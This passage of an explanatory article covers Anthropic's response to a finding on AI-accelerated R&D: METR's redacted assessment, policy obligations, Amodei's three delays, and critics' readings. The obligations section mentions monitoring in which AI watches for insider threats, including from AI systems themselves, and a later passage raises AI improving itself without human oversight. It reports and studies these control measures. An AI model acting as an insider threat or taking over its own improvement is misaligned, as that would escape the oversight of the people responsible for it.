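Forecasts are hard for outsiders to check, though. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or by when, and he found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers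 speed up. The material METR could not share included forecasts for future models. A company with less reason to be candid could use the same freedom to forecast whatever suited it, and the policy doesn't require anyone to publish a forecast that the threshold is still far away.

Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, now Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. There is also a safety reason to withhold them, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risks from faster research. But METR says the redactions leave the public relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

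### What the finding obliged Anthropic to do

The finding triggered Anthropic's own plans for this threshold, mainly security research, alignment audits and externally reviewed reports. Zinner describes one of these plans, an "eyes on everything" state in which the company records critical AI development work and uses AI to look for threats from insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves".

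Anthropic has to do and report these things, but none of them requires it to prove that automated research is safe before doing more. Two days after the finding became public, the company had said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more.

The finding may have had a stronger effect on Anthropic's promises to delay, but those promises also depend on evidence about competitors. OpenAI was working on the same problem with models of similar strength, so clear evidence of a lead would have been hard to find.

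### The delays of 30 November

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced three delays that went beyond these duties. Anthropic would pause general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It moved the start of its next pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It would also try waiting 14 days before using a new model for research on AI capabilities.

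The three measures place the burden of proof differently. The pause on releases is a rule-out standard for safeguards, since it lasts until the filters are better, although Anthropic decides when that is. Moving pretraining to January requires no proof, since training can begin then whatever anyone has learned in the meantime. The 14-day wait also ends after a set time, but it allows time for tests that could find a reason to stop. The earlier review of Mythos Preview before internal use lasted 24 hours.

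Only the wait directly addresses the danger behind the November finding. A model that speeds up research does so inside the company, and a pause on public releases wouldn't stop that. Such a pause could even widen the gap between what Anthropic's researchers use and what outsiders can examine. Brinsa had raised that worry three weeks earlier, writing that a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public record still ends with the previous generation.

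It's hard to find a clause in the policy that required any of this. In February, as Semafor reported, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. Apart from promises that depend on competitors, the remaining commitment was mainly to "strongly consider" pausing, which allows the measures Amodei announced without requiring them. Amodei calls the measures "voluntary and unilateral" and says he hopes to formalize them over time.

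He presents them as first steps toward a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control of the pace of frontier development. He is convinced that developers need to slow down, but he still thinks stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

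Some critics had wanted more than that before the essay appeared. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read METR's findings as a sign that AI might be able to improve itself without human help within a year. He praised Anthropic for giving METR access and accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but he also backed a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the full version. He noted that Anthropic had put the speedup at 1.5 or more in late September, and that within six weeks METR had estimated it at about 2. Estimates can therefore change substantially during a two-month delay.

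Cotra's reading is a reason to take even a short delay seriously. Moving pretraining from November to January gives people two more months to study the current models before their successors arrive, and they can get more done in those months than before if each month of automated research now yields what two used to. The benefit depends on Anthropic using the time for safety work rather than for finding faster ways to train the next model.
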